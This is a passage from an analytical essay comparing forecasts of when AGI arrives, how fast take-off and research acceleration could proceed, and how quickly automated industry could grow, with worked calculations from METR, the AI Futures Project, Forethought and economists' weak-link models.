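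In July 2026, the median forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus think that making today's language models larger won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that AI needs different methods first. Even if they are right, researchers could find those methods in five years or in fifty. Toby Ord spreads his probability over a broad range of dates. Lifland's forecast from December 2025 was also broad, giving coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

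| Forecaster | What has to exist | Method | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | model and judgement | April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | model and judgement | April 2026 | mid-2030 |
| METR | AI that does 99% of AI research and development | eight-parameter model | February 2026 | about 2032 |
| Metaculus | "first general AI system" | public forecasts | July 2026 | October 2032 |
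| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI that most of the panel recognises | survey | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI that most of the panel recognises | survey | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | machines better and cheaper at every task | survey | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | machines better and cheaper in every occupation | survey | October 2023 | 2116 |

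All of these medians except 2116 leave at least 75 years before 2126, a hundred years from today. The 2116 median leaves ten. Lifland's December forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that even coding automation would come too late to leave society more than about forty years before 2126.

### How much the wording matters

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is strange because the two questions are about nearly the same thing. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would still need a person. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider only what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

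Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

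The forecasts also depended heavily on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Some respondents named the years by which the chance of machines beating people at every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers put the 50% date 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two versions at random, so differences of opinion between the groups probably don't explain the gap. The headline date of 2047 combines the answers to both versions.

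Researchers in the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at that rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years.

In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would later judge that AI had progressed rapidly. The answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After readers criticized the wording, the institute corrected it in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. Its AGI question has a milder version of the same problem, because panelists forecast when their colleagues will agree that AGI exists, which may be after it does.

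### One measurement, many dates

METR's task time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve passes the chosen rate, usually 50%. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, an AI system may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

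The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, but a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so the point where the curve passes 50% lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a few successes can move it a lot. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

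METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 analysis, which used a revised set of tasks, found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland uses 4.5. Kokotajlo suspects that much of the recent speed came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they can't keep expanding as fast once it takes up most of their computing power.

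A forecaster also has to decide how long the horizon must be before AI can automate coding. Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered that to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He has also asked whether a one-month horizon might be enough, or whether it would take a horizon of a century. The table starts from a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, counts 2,000 working hours to a year, and assumes the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

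| 80% horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| One hundred years | September 2031 | September 2035 |

The doubling time may not stay constant either. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The AI Futures Project therefore expects each doubling to take less time than the last. In December 2025, switching to steady doubling delayed Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but also assuming a four-month doubling time brought it forward to 2030. METR criticises the group's model for depending heavily on the assumption that doublings speed up, because changing the parameter that controls this can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

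Time horizons also differ greatly between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Someone who thinks AI research is mostly easily checked coding will read METR's chart very differently from someone who thinks it depends on choosing the right experiment.

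### Dividing a century of work by a multiplier

Forecasts of take-off have much less data behind them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains how the *AI 2027* group estimated how long take-off would last. For each step between milestones, they guess how many years human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power. They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it. The multiplier rises during each step.

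| Step | Years with humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

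Suppose a step needs *H* human-only years and the multiplier climbs exponentially from *M₁* to *M₂* as the work gets done. The calendar time is then

T = H · (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

For the last step, this is *H* divided by about 594. The central estimate of 95 years becomes 0.16 years, or about 58 days. The interval, which runs from 2.4 years to a million years, becomes a day and a half to almost 1,700 years.

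The group's simulation gives an 80% interval for the last step of 0.01 years (about four days) to more than 100 years of calendar time, which implies at least a 10% chance that this step alone takes over a century. But even if the 95-year estimate were too low by a factor of 600, the step would still fit within a hundred years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their upper end is probably too high. They also assume no growth in computing power, though companies would keep buying chips.

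The interval is so wide because the uncertain quantity is an exponent. The forecast assumes that AI researchers improve by a fixed factor each time the total amount of research doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland count about 10 years of research up to AI that matches a median researcher at a leading company and, in their central case, 5 more to match the best one, which multiplies the total by 1.5. By definition, the gap from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5² = 2.25. The total rises from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years.

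They guess that the last gap is 1.5 times as large, which by the same arithmetic takes about 80 years to cross. The simulation, which varies the inputs, has a median of 95 years. If the last gap is instead 7.5 times as large, the upper end of their range, crossing it takes about 15,000 years. If getting from the median researcher to the best one also takes 10 years instead of 5, the answer is 2.6 million years.

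The multipliers are also mostly guesses. To estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a company whose staff work 30 times faster on the same computers. From informal polls, they estimate that having a thirtieth of the computing per unit of thinking time would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so the company would improve its software about 7 times faster. They raise this for extra copies and better researchers, and lower it because copies share blind spots, to get 26. Adjusting someone else's survey of AI company staff gives 24. Multiplying their guesses for each benefit gives 417, which they set aside as too high. Their estimate of the benefit of better researchers relies on eight friends who work or worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

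The simulation treats the multipliers as known, so the true uncertainty is wider than the published intervals. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take longer, with medians of 0.55 years and one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the whole take-off would last about one year.

### Longer take-offs

The group has since become less confident in such a short take-off. Its December 2025 model focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, although the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power offsets some of this slowdown.

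Lifland adjusted the model's results by judgement and gave a 30% chance that AI gets from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. His odds are higher than the model's mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware. In August 2026 the group made the modelled take-off somewhat slower by including the time needed to retrain AI after each improvement, which is similar to Ord's generation time. Halstead also assumed in a quarter of his simulations that getting from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything takes at least six months, to allow for unforeseen delays.

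Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an older report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. His best guess was that this needs 10,000 times more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms). He simulated rising investment and growing automation, and got a median of three years. Part of that period comes before AI can do most research, and most of the progress from that point to superintelligence comes after the period ends, so his three years don't contradict the one year in *AI 2027*.

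Grace and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways. First, they asked whether it is broadly correct to argue that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)". They also asked what would happen after machines can do every task. The median probability that technological progress would speed up dramatically worldwide was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So the median respondent doubted that take-off would be over within two years but thought it would probably be over within thirty.

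| Forecaster | Start and end | Method | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | superhuman coder to superintelligence | human-only years and multipliers | April 2025 | median about 1 year |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder to superintelligence | model and judgement | December 2025 | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Davidson, Open Philanthropy | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | growth simulation | 2023 | median 3 years |
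| Grace and colleagues | machines better at every task to vastly better in every profession | survey | October 2023 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

All of these forecasts imply that take-off will more likely than not last less than thirty years. If they are roughly right, the wait before take-off will usually take up more of the next hundred years than take-off itself.

### Why forecasters disagree

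Different definitions explain part of the spread. Someone could, without contradiction, expect an Automated Coder in 2029 and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI in 2045, because lawyers, managers and accountants do many things that coders don't. But Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestones with the same model and still differ by about two years on the Automated Coder. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that their forecasts for AI that matches top experts hadn't converged as the dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

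Forecasters also disagree about how far to trust trends in AI progress. In Kokotajlo's view, deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another over the last ten years. He takes two remaining limits seriously, AI's difficulty with learning continuously on the job and with learning from little data, but doubts that AI needs to overcome them before it can automate most AI research. LeCun and Marcus expect the limits of language models to matter much more. A trend in coding scores can't settle this disagreement, because a model might keep improving at coding without ever acquiring the abilities it lacks.

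The most important disagreement about take-off is how strong the software feedback loop is. The central case behind *AI 2027* implies that each doubling of research effort produces about four doublings of progress. Progress accelerates if that number is above 1. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022, and he later lowered it to 1.2. He mostly measures how much less computing new algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to give more weight to results that old algorithms couldn't have reached with any amount of computing, but these are much harder to measure. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that the number is probably near or below 1 once experiments and data count as inputs, so software would improve less than tenfold before the loop died out.

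Assumptions about the limit on software efficiency differ even more. According to *Takeoff Forecast*, Epoch AI's model has a default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, while Davidson's default is a trillion times.

Forecasters also treat physical and social delays differently. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, and Grace's AI Impacts survey covers only feasibility. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a product that people can buy, but excludes physical work, which is part of many of the hardest occupations to automate. Physical industry can also be a reason to expect a shorter take-off. Lifland expects automated chip production to help when software alone stalls, while others emphasise how long the factories take to build.

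Settling all these arguments would still leave a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How the forecasts have done so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But as a reader pointed out, the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three,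 so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

Something similar happened with METR's time horizon. In the April–May 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on these questions. That gives little reason to prefer one group's AGI date to the other's, though the two dates were only three years apart in the 2026 survey.

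The AI Futures Project compares actual AI progress with the predictions in its scenario, *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it said progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70–90%. Between the two estimates it changed its method and dropped some old predictions, so the higher figure may not mean that progress sped up. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's clearest misses were political and social. It had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group thinks hasn't happened. The group says its biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI.

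Older forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then later revised the date to 2040. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. The AI Futures Project considers the method's record surprisingly good, but Moravec's first date was wrong and Kurzweil's hasn't arrived. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, and the AI Futures Project reports that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing and algorithms.

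AI researchers' expectations haven't moved steadily in one direction. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, their forecast for when machines would beat people at every task moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Yet 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey had later forecast dates in 2023.

None of these results test a forecast of take-off length, which can't be tested until take-off begins. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little new evidence on take-off speeds over the following year, and thought progress would come mainly from arguing about how to model take-off.

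## How much faster technology could advance

When take-off ends, the world would have a huge supply of research labour and, at first, much the same technology as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, estimate how quickly the labour would turn into technology. They think a century of progress within a decade is more likely than not, and their argument has four premises:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
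2. AI research effort grows many times faster.
3. Once AI contributes as much research as all humans do, total effort grows at roughly AI's rate.
4. More effort means faster progress, despite diminishing returns.

The 4% figure is rounded from an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. At 4%, effort doubles about every 18 years. This growth can't speed up much for long, because the world's population grows by only about 1% a year.

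Forethought estimated how fast the number of AI researchers could grow by multiplying two trends. Better algorithms and bigger training runs were together cutting the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability roughly tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year. Forethought calls this 600 times faster than the growth in human researchers, because a 25-fold increase is 2,400% growth, compared with 4% for humans. The calculation below uses doublings instead, and the number of AI researchers would double about 80 times as often.

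Forethought defines parity as the point at which AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, it equals 4% of human effort a year before parity, and hardly anyone would notice its effect on the rate of progress. A year after parity, it equals 25 times human effort. Even if AI effort grows only fivefold a year, it rises from 20% of human effort to five times human effort over the same two years.

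Forethought expects parity within two decades, and a revised version of the paper says AI could match the best human researchers within "the coming decade or two". Many of the surveyed experts expect AGI later than that. A later arrival would delay the century-in-a-decade but not change its length, since Forethought starts counting the decade soon after parity.

The growth rates date from March 2025, and newer figures for software are higher. Forethought assumed that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. Recent work on the software feedback loop gives a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is a 6.3-fold gain each year. That would raise the growth of AI research effort from 25-fold to about 50-fold. But Forethought added a warning to its revised version that enlarging initial training runs may be yielding less than it used to. Neither change matters much to the argument, because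 its conservative case needs only fivefold growth.

### The calculation

Forethought uses the same equation as the standard model of AI improving AI, except that *A* is the technology of the whole economy and *L* is total research effort. Forethought measures *A* by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It sets λ to 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 30 times as fast, and β to 2.4, so ideas get harder to find quite quickly. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology then improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A "century" of progress means a hundred years at that rate, which makes technology about 3.5 times as productive.

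To progress ten times as fast, society first has to raise research effort by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find at ten times the usual rate, so effort also has to grow at ten times its usual rate, or 40% a year. Over a decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 1.4^10, or about 29. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620, which is the source of Forethought's figure of "600 or more".

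The figure is somewhat too low. Over a normal century, 4% annual growth multiplies effort by 1.04^100, or about 50, and the multiple is still 50, not 29, if the same growth happens in a decade. Using 50 raises the total to nearly 1,100. Effort also can't jump 21.5-fold immediately. If it instead grows steadily through the decade, much of it comes too late to contribute for long, and solving the equation shows that effort must grow about 2,700-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

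The argument still holds, because even the conservative case provides far more research effort. It assumes that training runs stop growing and no self-sustaining software feedback loop occurs, but software efficiency still rises 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running AI doubles every year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (The paper's closing summary says ten billion-fold, but its table and calculation use ten million.) Forethought finds that this would produce over 300 years' worth of progress in that decade. The equation gives about 280 years if effort grows steadily.

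Even the conservative case's ten-million-fold increase may be too high. Forethought assumes that halving the computation needed to train a model of a given ability also halves the computation needed to run it. But a scaling result it cites in a footnote implies that training efficiency must rise fourfold to halve the computation needed to run the model. A 10,000-fold gain in training efficiency would then allow only 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the conservative case would shrink to a 100,000-fold increase. That would still give about 175 years of progress.

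### How much the parameters matter

β drops out of the result completely if the past century was typical. A higher β makes future ideas harder to find, but it also means that a normal century contained less progress, and the two effects cancel. β matters only if ideas become harder to find than they used to be. If it doubled to 4.8 at parity, with the starting pace unchanged, ten million-fold growth in effort would give about 150 years of progress instead of 280.

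λ has a larger effect, as solving the same equation for several values shows.

| λ | Speed-up from 100 times as many researchers | Growth in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress from ten million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100× | about 900-fold | 310 years |
| 0.75 | 32× | about 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 10× | about 27,000-fold | 220 years |
| 0.25 | 3.2× | about 32 million-fold | 86 years |

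The conservative case yields less than a century of progress only if λ is below about 0.27, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by a fifth or less. Forethought cites evidence that λ is above 0.5. It may be close to 1 for AI. Adding researchers has historically brought diminishing returns partly because less able people entered research as the profession grew, but extra copies of an AI are as able as the first.

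Changing the form of the equation weakens Forethought's case more than changing its parameters. Phil Trammell, according to Forethought, suggested that progress might depend on the logarithm of effort. This would happen if researchers soon finished all the work they could do in parallel and then had to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Ten million times as much effort would then make progress about 13 times faster by the end of the decade but only about seven times faster on average, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress even if ideas don't get harder to find. Forethought acknowledges that its case "no longer seems clear" in this version.

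### Work that can't be sped up

The basic calculation counts only the thinking that research requires, but researchers also need equipment, materials, and time for things to grow, react or wear out. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* questions whether a shortage of very skilled workers is the main limit on technological progress.

Speeding up only one part of a process has a limited effect on the total time. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a shopper who spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes but makes the whole trip only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only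 three times faster.

In general, if a share *f* of the time can't be shortened and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

The speed-up stays below 1/f however large *k* becomes. A tenfold gain therefore requires *f* to be below 10%. If *f* is 5%, the rest of the work has to become 19 times faster for a tenfold gain. If *f* is 30%, even infinitely fast thought can't make research more than about 3.3 times faster.

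This limit applies to steps that depend on one another. A plant breeder who needs ten generations of wheat can learn much more per year by growing a thousand strains side by side, but still has to wait ten generations. So *f* depends on how much of a field's progress comes from long chains of experiments rather than many independent ones. No good estimate of *f* exists for research as a whole.

Forethought does allow for physical inputs in a footnote. Because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending, Forethought replaces *L* with C^0.7 · P^0.3, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. If *P* doesn't grow, ten million times as much thinking still gives about 170 years of progress in the decade. But under this formula, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories, which many economists dispute.

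### Weak links

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Forethought's formula sets it at 1, which means that extra thinking always speeds up progress, without any ceiling. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs eventually limit the pace of progress, however abundant the others are. Economists call tasks that limit progress in this way weak links.

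Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. Their model allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that resisted automation could hold growth back (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of these weak links are gone.

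Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out what this means for research itself. He divides research into tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and assumes that machines now account for a third of the spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, his model gives these upper limits:

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Most that research can speed up |
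|---|---|
| Half of what machines already do | 1.44× |
| Everything machines already do | 2.25× |
| That, plus a quarter of what people do | 4× |
| That, plus half of what people do | 9× |
| That, plus 90% of what people do | 225× |

The number of tasks that AI can take over matters much more than how good it is at each one. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over slightly more than half of human tasks.

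These limits are more generous than 1/f. If AI takes over half of the human tasks, the other half account for a third of the original spending, so 1/f would allow a threefold gain. Jones gets a ninefold gain because laboratories can spend the money they save on the remaining tasks and put three times as many people on them. A tenfold gain then requires the remaining tasks to account for less than about 32% of the original spending, whereas 1/f would require them to take less than 10% of the time. Hiring more people doesn't make wheat ripen sooner, so 1/f still applies to waiting. Jones also assumes that laboratories can hire at today's wages, which wouldn't hold if every laboratory wanted the same scarce technicians.

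Some evidence suggests that the elasticity is low. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about 0.5, but they studied how the people in a team complement one another, and AI may complement people differently. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. An online commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objects that if the elasticity were this low, AI companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computing as chips got cheaper, which seems clearly false. That is a good reason not to apply one number to every field.

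Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, with an elasticity of 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP, output would rise by only about 19%. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by 50%, with 0.75 it would more than triple, and with 1 there would be no limit. The 19% figure seems implausibly low, partly because the calculation assumes the work done on other tasks stays the same. If the freed workers and machines moved to those tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by about 78% instead of 19%.

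Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If AI continues the general pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The historical estimates behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". For private business as a whole, they find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

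Jones and Tonetti also address a different question from Forethought's. They simulate growth if automation spreads at past rates, while Forethought considers what happens after AI can do almost all the thinking in research. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement mostly to weak links, but the date of automation matters too. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, partly on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. If AI does take over nine-tenths of what human researchers do, Benjamin Jones's model allows for many times a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

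### Ways around the bottlenecks

Forethought replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields can't hold it back. Even without any progress in medicine or particle physics, there could be a century's worth of progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. But how much the slowest fields matter depends on the kind of average. Suppose half of all fields advance 20 times faster and the other half don't speed up. The ordinary average is 10.5 times faster. If the fields' results are useful only in combination, the harmonic mean, about 1.9 times faster, is a better measure.

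The ordinary average makes sense for counting discoveries, and Forethought's main concern is that many discoveries in a short time would force hurried decisions. New weapons could do that even if medicine did not advance. But Forethought's calculation uses total factor productivity, which depends on how well the parts of an economy work together. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. Rapid progress in one field, such as mathematics, is a poor substitute for progress in another, such as dementia research.

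Better-designed experiments help in every field. With abundant AI labour, a laboratory could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing its next experiment and analysing the results, and could search old data for answers nobody had noticed. If experiments take up 30% of research time and better design cuts the number needed to a third, the maximum speed-up rises from 3.3 to 10. That would be just enough, but only if thought were infinitely fast. Good design reduces the number of experiments more easily than the length of each one, so it helps least with questions about slow processes such as ageing.

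Simulation can remove the wait for experiments entirely where researchers know the underlying rules or have plenty of data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, and Forethought estimates that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from structures already determined by experiment, and a protein's shape is only one of many things a drug designer needs to know. Jones uses it as an example of an enormous gain on one task that has done little by itself to speed up work on the wider problem. Simulation should therefore save the most time in fields such as materials science and robotics, and less in fields where nobody yet knows what to simulate.

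Robotic laboratories could take over the physical work of experiments. A robot running around the clock works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a technician on a 40-hour week, so longer hours alone wouldn't give a tenfold gain. Running many more laboratories at once would help more. But those laboratories have to be built first, and *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that some technologies may not speed up until industry has grown enough to supply the equipment for their experiments. Until then, Forethought expects people to move from desk jobs to laboratory work, with AI directing them.

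These replies make a century of progress in a decade plausible for fields that depend mostly on thought and computation. They leave it uncertain for technology as a whole. Forethought's estimate of "more likely than not" seems too confident, because it depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI doing research.

### What a century would bring

Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a one-off gain in speed fades unless effort keeps growing faster than before. A tenfold speed-up would therefore give less than a thousand years of progress in a hundred years. The table applies Forethought's equation, with λ = 0.75, to the hundred years after parity. In the middle three rows, AI multiplies the pace of research once and human effort keeps growing at 4% a year. In the last row, total effort grows ten-million-fold in the first decade and then stops growing.

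| What AI does to research | Progress in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 years' worth |
| Makes it 2.25 times faster, once | 126 |
| Makes it 10 times faster, once | 175 |
| Makes it 225 times faster, once | 279 |
| Forethought's conservative case | 436 |

The economists and Forethought therefore disagree less about how far technology would advance over a century than over a decade. They disagree more about when in the century the advances would come. In Forethought's conservative case, about 280 of the 436 years' worth of progress come in the first decade, 86 in the second, and about 70 in the remaining eighty years. Society would get most of its new technology early, then have several decades of much slower change to decide how to use it. If weak links slow progress, the technology would instead arrive gradually throughout the century, and some of it might come too late to help society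 meet the deadline.

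## How fast industry could grow, and where it would stop

New technology does little for most people until somebody makes it in quantity. So far, the supply of workers has limited how fast that can happen. A country can build more factories, but it needs people to run them. An industrial explosion would begin once AI and robots removed that limit.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three stages. At first, capable robots are scarce, so AI designs the machines and directs the people who build them. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the manual work of mining ore, making parts, and assembling more robots, factories and power plants, so industry can grow as fast as the machines can copy themselves. With today's physical technology, industry would double about once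 a year. Eventually machines might build things molecule by molecule, as living cells do, and double in days or weeks.

### Doubling once a year

A separate calculation supports the one-year figure. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He treated robots and computer chips as two more industrial products.

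Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which machines worth $100 produce $70 of new machines a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and of replacing whatever wears out. If the new machines go straight to work making more machines, the stock doubles in about a year. With 402 industries, the surplus also has to come in the right proportions, because a robot factory can't use extra steel in place of missing motors. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that grows fastest.

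Binder estimates that the economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. If the economy stopped burning fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years. The US economy grows far more slowly today because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing more would be pointless without more workers to use the machines.

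The calculation assumes no new technology and uses 2017 production methods suited to human workers, so it could underestimate how fast industry would grow. It also ignores the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out, which pushes the estimate too high. Doubling every year or two seems a fair estimate for industry that is already fully automated.

The case for days or weeks is weaker. It relies partly on experience curves, the tendency of mass-produced goods to get cheaper by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles. Forethought's example is solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a price drop of about 27% per doubling. If the time a robot factory needs to copy itself fell at the same rate, it would drop from a year to about a week after 12 doublings, which would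 take three and a half years. But by then industry would be about 4,000 times its original size and, as the next calculation shows, not far from filling the Earth.

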